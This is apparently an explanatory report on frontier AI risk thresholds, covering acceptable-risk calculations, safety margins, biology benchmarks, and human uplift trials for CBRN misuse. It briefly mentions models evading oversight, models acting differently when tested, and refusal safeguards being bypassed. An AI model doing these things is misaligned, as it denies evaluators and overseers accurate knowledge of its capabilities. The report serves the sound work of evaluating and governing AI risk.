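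The threshold depends less on p if the developer expresses it as an absolute increase. In every row of the table, the model may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, which is the accepted 0.01 attacks divided by ten attempts. Koessler and colleagues also recommend absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

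But such a small increase is hard to detect. An uplift trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual level of statistical significance. Researchers can use an easier task, at which more people succeed, but must then decide how the result applies to a real attack. If they assume that the model would multiply an attacker's chances by the same amount, they need p again to calculate the added risk. If they assume that it would add the same number of percentage points, they may badly overstate the effect on a task at which almost everyone fails.

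AI may also increase N, for example by making an attack seem feasible to people who would not otherwise have tried. An uplift trial would not measure this increase. Suppose p is 0.1% and twenty groups try instead of ten. The extra attempts alone add 0.01 attacks a year, which reaches the limit even if the model does not improve anyone's chances. If the model also doubles each group's chance of success, it adds 0.03 attacks a year, three times the limit.

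The same calculation shows how strong the safeguards must be. With ten attempts and p at 0.1%, a model that makes success eleven times as likely would add 0.1 attacks a year, ten times the limit. Its developer could stay within the limit by denying the model's help to nine of the ten groups.

Campos and colleagues propose a way to connect these estimates to a benchmark. A developer could ask experts which cybersecurity tasks a model would need to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would form a benchmark whose score corresponded to an estimated amount of uplift. The score would be easier to interpret than most benchmark scores, but the estimate would rest on the experts' judgement, so someone would still have to check whether criminals with the model actually did that much better.

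Given these uncertainties, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company with good reason to distrust a risk estimate might keep its capability threshold even if the estimate suggested moving it. Koessler and colleagues still see value in trying to estimate likelihood. In 2024, companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause a disaster rather than how likely it was to do so, which could make their thresholds unnecessarily strict.

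### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Both papers conclude that regulators should ultimately set the acceptable risk. Campos and colleagues point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit rather than manufacturers. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

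AI companies already choose a level of risk whenever they decide which safeguards are sufficient, but they don't state that level, so outsiders cannot easily judge or dispute it. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want companies to write down the level of risk they accept and consult the public about it. The Frontier Model Forum also says that decisions about acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits need public debate.

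Governments also hold some of the necessary information. As Koessler and colleagues note, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on the number, abilities and motives of potential attackers. A company is therefore better placed to estimate m in the formula, and a government to estimate N and p, so neither can calculate the added risk well alone.

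A regulator could not simply borrow a limit from another industry. According to a study cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. If an attack killed that many people, the example's one-per-century limit would be 10,000 times looser than the loosest of these. With a limit of one in a million, ten attempts and p at 0.1%, the model could multiply an attacker's chances by no more than 1.0001, which would rule out almost any help.

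Some of those limits apply to a single installation or tunnel, whereas people can use an AI model anywhere in the world, so a looser limit may be reasonable. The regulator would also have to decide whether the limit covered one model or the whole industry. If five developers each released a model that added 0.01 attacks a year, they would together add 0.05, so a limit for each model would have to be stricter than a limit for them all. US regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches. They once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

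Regulators could account for the benefits of AI by accepting a higher risk. There is a precedent in the maritime industry, where regulators used company revenues to estimate how much social benefit aviation provides per expected death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, because revenues may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

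Google DeepMind can also weigh benefits after a model has crossed a threshold. It may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It considers what other companies' models can do and how well those companies protect them, which raises the question of what baseline to use.

Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk should weigh the benefits then, before a particular release is at stake. A company that weighs them again just before a launch has a strong commercial reason to find them large enough. Many industries limit this problem with two risk thresholds. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of lowering it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

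### A margin before the danger point

A threshold is of little use if the developer discovers too late that a model has crossed it. For example, a model meets one part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculates that at least three further generations of models could appear before OpenAI knew it had reached the threshold. He acknowledges that this is a backstop to an earlier indicator, a research agent with superhuman ability, but thinks that indicator would also come too late.

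Flynn and colleagues present Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels as a way to catch less extreme risks sooner, but these levels do more than warn early that a model is approaching a critical level. The tracked level for CBRN weapons concerns attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm", while the critical level concerns severe harm. A model could therefore help with smaller attacks without being close to enabling a catastrophe. For a model at a tracked level, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but does not require the safety case that it reviews at a critical level.

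Google DeepMind's safety margin is a separate "alert threshold" set slightly below each critical level. It is meant to catch models that might otherwise reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, the company examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually centres on safeguards. If the model is still far from that level and the company finds the risk acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by changing when warnings occur. The framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how large the margin is.

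The right safety margin depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them and how long it needs to prepare safeguards. Suppose a model may at most double an attacker's chance of success. If m is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance, the limit is m = 2. Suppose also that m − 1 doubles every six months. A developer that tests every three months and has its safeguards ready should act when m reaches about 1.7. If it needs another six months to build them, it should act at about 1.35. Faster progress or slower preparation would require acting even earlier.

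Most companies do not commit to the testing schedule that such a calculation needs. Seven of the twelve in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored 10% or less on specifying how often they would test. Naver, a South Korean company, scored well for committing to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Only Anthropic received full marks, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

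A developer can also reduce the margin it needs by preparing earlier. Campos and colleagues recommend predicting which thresholds a model is likely to cross before training begins, based on the relationship between computing power and capability. The developer can then build the safeguards during training instead of starting after testing, when a release date is close.

Google DeepMind includes another kind of margin in its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns whether a model could evade basic oversight. A model reaches this level when the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control, so uncertainty counts towards crossing the threshold. The company's CBRN levels, by contrast, require a finding that the model provides uplift. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the tracked levels an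 improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Numbers or words

Few companies have stated the numbers needed to derive a threshold from risk. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, and eight scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. OpenAI scored higher because it put figures on its threshold for AI research. No company expressed its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but did not say what probability of that harm it would accept.

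The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on the work of Campos and colleagues, which draws on aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI led both projects. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is aspirational and that the scores involve judgement. They found that no company set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards could fail, which seems to conflict with xAI's limit of one answer in 20 restricted queries. They assessed what companies had promised, not whether the thresholds were well chosen or the companies kept to them.

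Some of the results are now out of date. Google DeepMind lost marks for using a single capability level in most areas, but has since introduced the tracked levels. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the assessment.

A developer could reply that setting a premature numerical threshold, such as "2.0 times", would give a false impression of precision. The worked example supports this concern, since uncertainty about p can move the acceptable multiple from 1.1 to 11. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that numerical risk estimates for AI often come from consulting experts.

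But replacing the number with "meaningful" does not remove the uncertainty. The developer still has to decide how much help is too much, and may do so only after seeing the results. Giving a range would be more honest than using either a single figure or an undefined word. If p is between 0.01% and 1% and the other assumptions hold, a model that makes success twenty times as likely is over the limit for every value of p in that range, and one that makes success 5% more likely is always under it. The developer needs a better estimate of p only for models that make success between 1.1 and 11 times as likely.

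## How do benchmark scores work as triggers, and where do they fail?

A low benchmark score can justify leaving a model's safeguards as they are, but in biology the leading models now beat human experts on most of the common tests. Those models' scores therefore don't show whether they have crossed a threshold.

### From questions to a cut-off

To use a score as a trigger, a developer has to choose the tasks, measure how well people do on them, get the best performance it can from the model, and set the score at which it will act. The best-known example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025.

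According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions, many of which combine text and images. Many questions came from practical problems in the experts' experiments, and the writers tried to avoid anything a web search would answer. To earn a point, a respondent must select every correct statement in a list, so guessing rarely works.

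How well a benchmark measures real danger depends heavily on its tasks. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI developers' biological tests for the research organisation Epoch AI. They consider the VCT much more informative about real danger than the other two most-used public tests, WMDP and LAB-Bench. WMDP often resembles a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers general biology research, and some of its questions require the model to find an error that the test's writers inserted into a published procedure. In real life, someone following the procedure could look up the correct version.

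*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. A model that reaches this score answers such questions about as well as an expert adviser would. But the expert average is too high for a safety limit, because a virologist who scored only 15% could still teach a novice a great deal. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that companies were starting to set limits so high that real virologists, who have enough skill to cause serious harm, would not count as a concern.

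The developer then has to get the model's best performance. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, commits the company to testing a version that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, using the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may later turn out to be able to do.

The cut-off also needs to allow for chance. If the 322 questions are a fair sample of the problems that matter, a model able to solve 22% of such problems would usually score between about 17.5% and 26.5%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 revision of the VCT with 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Experts averaged 21.1% on those 107 questions, and a model exactly as good as the experts could score anywhere from 13% to 29%. If a developer sets its cut-off at the expert average, a score one point below it is therefore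 very weak evidence that the model is less capable than the experts.

The leading models already scored well above the expert average when the VCT appeared. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. Among older models, GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts, and o1 ranked at the 89th percentile. OpenAI had released o1 in December 2024, four months before SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test, so a VCT score could not have delayed its release.

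Scores have risen since. The highest in the table on TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page is 48%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that scored higher on the VCT than any other model it had tested.

### The numbers that companies wrote down

Few companies have committed to act on a particular score. According to METR, Magic's and xAI's policies relied most on numerical benchmarks.

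| Policy | What the company measured | Figure | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test | Above 50% | Tests for dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards |
| xAI draft, February 2025 | Score on the VCT | A placeholder, "e.g. 15%" | Left for a later version |
| xAI, August and December 2025 | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries | Below 1 in 20 | Deployment |
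| xAI, August and December 2025 | Dishonest answers on MASK, an honesty test | Below 1 in 2 | Deployment |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk tiers | None | An overall judgement |

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, checked its models' scores on a general programming test at the end of each training run. If a model passed 50%, Magic had to add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. It promised to halt development if those tests weren't ready. Passing 50% triggered only more testing, and safeguards would follow only if those tests found dangerous capabilities. A programming test is good enough to trigger more testing for coding and cyberattacks, since a false alarm leads only to some extra work. But Magic's policy also covered biological weapons, and a model could become dangerous in biology while it was still mediocre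 at programming.

The VCT figure in xAI's *Risk Management Framework Draft* (2025) would have been a more direct trigger. The draft gave a placeholder threshold of 15% alongside the expert average of 22.1%, and xAI said it would choose the real thresholds later. It never adopted the VCT threshold. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) listed the VCT among its benchmarks without a cut-off and kept the two deployment conditions xAI had set in August.

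The honesty condition was lenient, since a model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time on MASK would have passed. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The condition on restricted queries almost certainly applied with the safeguards on, although xAI did not say so. It set the figure for "system deployment", and its deployed system includes refusal training and filters. Its later results fit this reading. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost none of a set of harmful requests in chat, and with at most 2% when testers tried to trick it. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks carried out with tools, the failure rate was 30%. That is far above one in 20, but xAI's condition covered only biology and chemistry queries.

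xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. It now refers to risk tiers without putting figures on them, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Benchmarks are one of the methods that xAI may use to gather that evidence, alongside human uplift studies. The change leaves outsiders with no figure to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the leading developers' updated frameworks, which it found sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

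### What a score is good for

Developers rely on benchmarks mainly for practical reasons. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's recent model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

Because a computer can grade the answers, developers can use benchmarks during training, when a trial with human participants would be too slow. Google DeepMind may run its automated tests after each main stage of training and on several candidate versions of a model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at set points in development.

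Repeating the same questions also allows comparisons between companies. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of results for models from nine companies over more than three years. Ho and Berg found that developers disclosed too little about any other kind of evaluation to allow easy comparison.

Low scores are more useful than high ones. Ho and Berg regard a poor result on the biological benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call a good result "highly ambiguous". Under the policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the company presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have already found to be definitely below that threshold.

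A low benchmark score rules out a dangerous capability only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the benchmark measures and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

### Tests that models outgrow

Benchmarks lose their value for ruling out a capability as models approach full marks, a problem known as saturation. By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that, of the three most common tests, WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated and only the VCT was not. On WMDP, o1 scored around 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. On ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, o3 scored 78%, compared with 79% for experts.

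A score of 48% on the VCT still leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the test can still rank models. But developers can no longer use it to show that a leading model knows less than a virologist. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude went from underperforming world-class experts on the test to comfortably exceeding them within a year.

Harder tests stay useful for somewhat longer. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes three tasks in which models had to work with software, not just answer questions. Every model tested beat the median human expert on all three, and on two of them, at least one model had a perfect score in every run. On another SecureBio test, World Class Bio, which covers very rare expert knowledge, the unreleased model that set the VCT record did no better than earlier OpenAI models. The developer's choice of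 test can therefore determine whether a new model appears more dangerous than its predecessors.

### Faulty and leaked questions

Benchmark scores can also be wrong because the grading is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that developers had widely used to compare coding models. The benchmark uses automated tests to check each solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole benchmark. If a developer had set its trigger at a score of 90%, a model that solved every problem correctly might never have reached it.

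OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark problems. Such a leak raises the score and can hide the first fault, because a model that has memorized the expected solution will pass a test that wrongly rejects every other correct one. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

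SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, and it had thousands of users who could have noticed these faults. Tests of dangerous biology have to be more private. Developers share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, and its writers aimed for questions that nobody could find online. Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer people to spot a wrong answer. Developers can reduce leakage further by filtering test material out of their training data. Reflection AI lists this "decontamination" among the steps in training its model Beam.

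### One model, two scores

The same model can get very different scores depending on how testers set it up. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an extreme example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on the same day with a set-up that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view.

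The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, since it gives none of them a special advantage. But a safety trigger is meant to guard against people who will use whatever set-up works best, so if they could get the features used to score 99.9%, the developer should go by that score. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but if a test that did had produced these two scores, an 80% cut-off would have led to opposite decisions about the same model.

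Refusals can distort a score just as badly. On two other SecureBio tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses 90% of the questions cannot score above 10%, even if it could answer all of them correctly. SecureBio corrected for this by looking at the questions the models answered, but those may be easier or harder than the rest. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a better solution, which was to test both the version OpenAI planned to launch and a copy without refusals.

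Models may also perform differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Steps that no question covers

Even a perfect score on a sound test leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Ho and Berg examined two objections from experts who doubt that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. Neither question-and-answer tests nor trials in which people only write plans measure this skill. The second is that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. The developers' evaluations barely covered this obstacle.

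Ho and Berg think both objections have some force but are not decisive. Virologists do not seem to regard physical skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. An attacker may also need the kind of advice the VCT measures, on problems that can be described in words. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make such weapons, but that the risk was hard to rule out. Only trials with people can test whether higher scores lead to better results when people use the models.

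Developers have reason to doubt that a high score means danger, because benchmarks don't test the physical steps. This gap doesn't weaken a low score as evidence against danger, since someone who cannot get sound advice still faces the physical obstacles.

### What the reports leave out

Outsiders can judge a score only if the developer explains its method, and many reports omit basic details. Four of the eight developers that Ho and Berg reviewed (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological evaluations by June 2025. Anthropic had published the most, but one of its thresholds was still confusing. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, it set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the model's users would have needed 125%. This could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but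 Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard to fill such gaps, focusing on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, developers should state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, how they elicited its best performance, how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the result is. If there is a human comparison, they should also describe who took part and how the participants' task differed from the model's.

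These details can change what a score means. For example, OpenAI made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions open-ended when it tested o3. McCaslin and colleagues accept that this can make a test more useful, but a reader who didn't know about the change might compare the result with scores on the easier version. They also warn against reporting results only for models with safeguards, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

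Two checklist items matter most for triggers: a developer should state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and whether it recorded in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong. Without a commitment made in advance, a developer whose model scores 45% can decide afterwards that the cutoff should have been 50%. STREAM also calls for developers to report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, because a company that gets its scores the day before a launch has little time to act on them.

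STREAM allows developers to withhold details that could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. This would also help with private tests such as the VCT, whose questions the public cannot inspect. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could meet every item on the checklist with a saturated test and a cut-off that was far too high.

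## How is human uplift measured and turned into a decision?

The result of an uplift trial depends on whom the researchers recruit, what they let the control group use and what they count as success. A trial of typical size can detect only a large effect. The developer also needs a rule for which results trigger safeguards. Amazon published such a rule in 2026, along with the results of applying it.

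Researchers keep many of these trials secret or publish only the headline result, so much of the practical knowledge comes from the people who run them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of these people in July and August 2025 for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials). The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them in biology, with a median of 110 participants. Only three studies had more than 1,000. Just one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect the experience of outside researchers.

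### The people, the task and the result

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they look for people who resemble them in ways that seem relevant, such as education and experience. Cost and convenience also affect the choice. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recruited law students for a study of legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive. Developers sometimes test their own employees, or only people with a security clearance. McCaslin and colleagues, whose reporting standard includes provisional advice on uplift studies, warn that both groups may know more than the attackers in the threat model.

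Uplift also depends on participants' skill with AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used a chatbot would probably gain little from one, but might succeed after six months of practice. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore measure today's uplift accurately but underestimate the uplift two years after release. For tests of what a model could do at worst, most of the people McCaslin and colleagues consulted wanted participants who already knew how to use AI or had been trained to. Researchers who provide this training should give it to both groups, because it could also teach participants some biology.

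Researchers can replace the dangerous work with a harmless substitute, either a written plan or actual laboratory work. Plans are cheaper to collect and let people choose their own approach, but many of the experts McCaslin and colleagues consulted considered them a highly dubious substitute for a real attempt. Laboratory tasks test practical skill, but usually with only one method, because researchers cannot supply equipment for every possible one. A model that doesn't help with that method may still help with another.

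A task can also be too easy to reveal uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a harmless three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five without AI completed all the stages within two attempts, which left little room for o1 to improve the results. Experts had helped participants who got stuck, so the task may have been harder than this suggests.

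Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish. But if the task is so hard that nobody in either group finishes, the trial will show no difference. They therefore suggest dividing the task into stages and letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. A trial could then show that a model helps with the first three stages, even if everyone fails the fourth.

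Their results also show why researchers need to choose the main outcome in advance. On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed all the stages. After two attempts, three people without AI and four with it had done so. A laboratory test confirmed the product for two people without AI and three with it. The model's apparent advantage is therefore one person or two, depending on how success is defined. With groups this small, even a two-person gap would arise by chance about half the time if the model had no effect.

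*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, contains 33 guidelines based on practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They include naming a single primary outcome before the trial begins, having graders score the work without knowing who used AI, and checking that the graders agree. Unlike graders, participants inevitably know whether they are using a chatbot, and those who expect it to help may try harder. The guidelines have not yet been validated in practice.

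Researchers also have to keep the control group from using chatbots. This is harder than withholding a drug in a drug trial, because participants can open a chatbot at home. Such help usually makes the model being tested look less useful than it is, because it improves the control group's results. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the trial in which participants could admit to cheating without penalty.

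The model may change during a trial. One interviewee found that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was preparing its study. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers give researchers a fixed version for the whole trial. Researchers also need to decide whether to test that version with its safeguards on, since refusals can hide a capability in a trial as they can on a benchmark.

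### A baseline that moves

In the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, the control groups' resources ranged from basic internet search to advice from human experts. If researchers allow today's public tools, the baseline rises as AI models spread, whereas Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is fixed at 2023.

For example, suppose 5% of novices can complete a task with the tools available in 2023. Each year a developer releases a model that raises the success rate by three percentage points, and by the following year everyone has access to something as good.

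| Trial | Success with public tools at the time | Success with the new model | Gain over those tools | Gain over 2023 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5% | 8% | 3 points (1.6 times) | 3 points (1.6 times) |
| Second year | 8% | 11% | 3 points (1.4 times) | 6 points (2.2 times) |
| Third year | 11% | 14% | 3 points (1.3 times) | 9 points (2.8 times) |
| Fourth year | 14% | 17% | 3 points (1.2 times) | 12 points (3.4 times) |

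If the threshold is a gain of ten points, the fourth model crosses it against the fixed baseline, but no model crosses it when the baseline moves. If uplift is measured as a ratio against current tools, the models seem to become less dangerous each year, although novices are now more than three times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem.

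Measuring uplift against the moving baseline is useful for estimating how much difference one company would make by withholding its model. If novices can already get nearly the same help elsewhere, withholding it would make little difference. But every company can make this argument about the others, and together they can raise the risk substantially without any of them reporting much uplift.

Anthropic limits its use of this argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with other models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves.

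A fixed baseline is harder to use in a trial. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers limit the control group to online resources like those available in 2023. But search engines and many websites now include AI-generated answers, so researchers have to block some of them or find another workaround. To apply Anthropic's baseline, they would also need working copies of the 2023 models. Even then, participants would not match the users of 2023, because people have had several more years to learn how to get good answers from a chatbot.

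Researchers could avoid choosing between the two baselines by running a trial with three groups: one with 2023 tools, one with today's public tools and one with the new model. Comparing the new model's group with the 2023 group would show how far the risk has risen since 2023, and comparing it with the public-tools group would show how much the new model adds. With groups of the same size, this would take 50% more people than an ordinary two-group trial.

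### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed to detect a rise depends on both success rates, not just on the difference between them. A standard approximation for each group is:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of a depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, which would wrongly find a difference in one trial in 20 if the model had no effect. The value of b is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

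For a rise from 6% to 12%, the part of the formula after (a + b)² equals 45. Since (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, each group needs about 353 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter 0.5% level for novel claims, which raises a to 2.81 and the group size to about 600.

| Success without the model | Success with it | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
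|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 353 | 600 |
| 60% | 66% | 1,010 | 1,720 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 | 3,930 |

Few trials are this large. The largest laboratory trial in Amazon's review of earlier studies had 153 participants, about 76 per group. If 6% of the control group succeeded, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the model raised success to about 21%. At the 0.5% significance level, it would have to reach about 27%. These figures are slightly optimistic because the approximation works poorly when a group has only four or five successes.

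If people in the control group cheat, the trial needs more participants. Suppose a fifth of them secretly use a model that helps as much as the one being tested. The control group's success rate would rise from 6% to 7.2%, and researchers would need about 590 people in each group, instead of 353, to detect the smaller difference.

A trial that finds no significant difference may therefore be weak evidence about whether a model is safe. Suppose five of 76 people succeed without the model and nine of 76 succeed with it. The difference is about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the result) of about −4 to +14. The model may not help at all or may triple the success rate. This result justifies a rule-out only if the developer would accept a rise of 14 points.

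The stricter 0.5% level makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect that should trigger safeguards. The guidelines recommend it because early false findings could set bad precedents in a new field. But with 353 people in each group, the chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% falls from 80% to about 50% under the stricter level. For a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm. The guidelines allow a less strict level for direct replications and for very large trials registered in advance, but neither exception covers a small trial of a new model.

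One alternative is to test whether uplift is below a stated limit. If the true success rate is 6% in both groups, a trial with about 246 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of six percentage points or more. Ruling out a rise of one point would take almost 9,000 per group. This approach requires the developer to decide how much uplift it can tolerate, which a significance test does not.

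### Amazon's rule

Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons uses the words "material" and "reliably" without specifying an amount. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turns these words into numerical tests and applies the tests to an unreleased model. The team included Amazon staff and specialists from the consultancy Nemesys Insights.

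Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. For nuclear weapons, participants needed no coursework and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. The researchers excluded complete beginners from the other three domains because they doubted that beginners could act on the model's advice. They excluded experts because experts might already be capable of an attack.

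Three groups of participants wrote plans for a fictional attacker. The first group planned for six hours with a search engine, then spent four hours on a second day revising their plans with the model. The second group used only the search engine, and the third used only the model. Gupta and colleagues measured uplift on new plans by comparing the third group's work with the first-day work of the other two. They measured uplift on revised plans by comparing the first group's second-day work with its first-day work.

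At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Facilitators had removed phrases that would reveal this. If the graders disagreed widely, another expert joined them. The graders scored each stage of a plan on an 11-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chance that each stage and the whole plan would succeed.

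The model counted as providing material uplift if at least one of these measures passed two tests. The improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when researchers check many measures. It also had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. The measure had to pass both tests for new plans and for revised plans.

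Gupta and colleagues added three criteria. At least 10% of the sampled conversations had to contain instruction that experts rated as expert-level, and more than 70% of the plans had to involve some technical instruction from the model. For reliability, the average estimated chance of success had to exceed a threshold based on past attempts at such attacks. A domain had to meet every criterion for an overall finding of uplift, and only the radiological domain did.

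| Domain | Plans made with the model | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery (bar) | Chance of mass casualties (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 94 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 78 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 91 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Each chance in the table is the lower of two averages, the technical experts' and the security experts'. For nuclear weapons, "delivery" means obtaining and smuggling the material.

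The model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in only one. A developer that used instruction quality as its trigger would have declared all four thresholds crossed.

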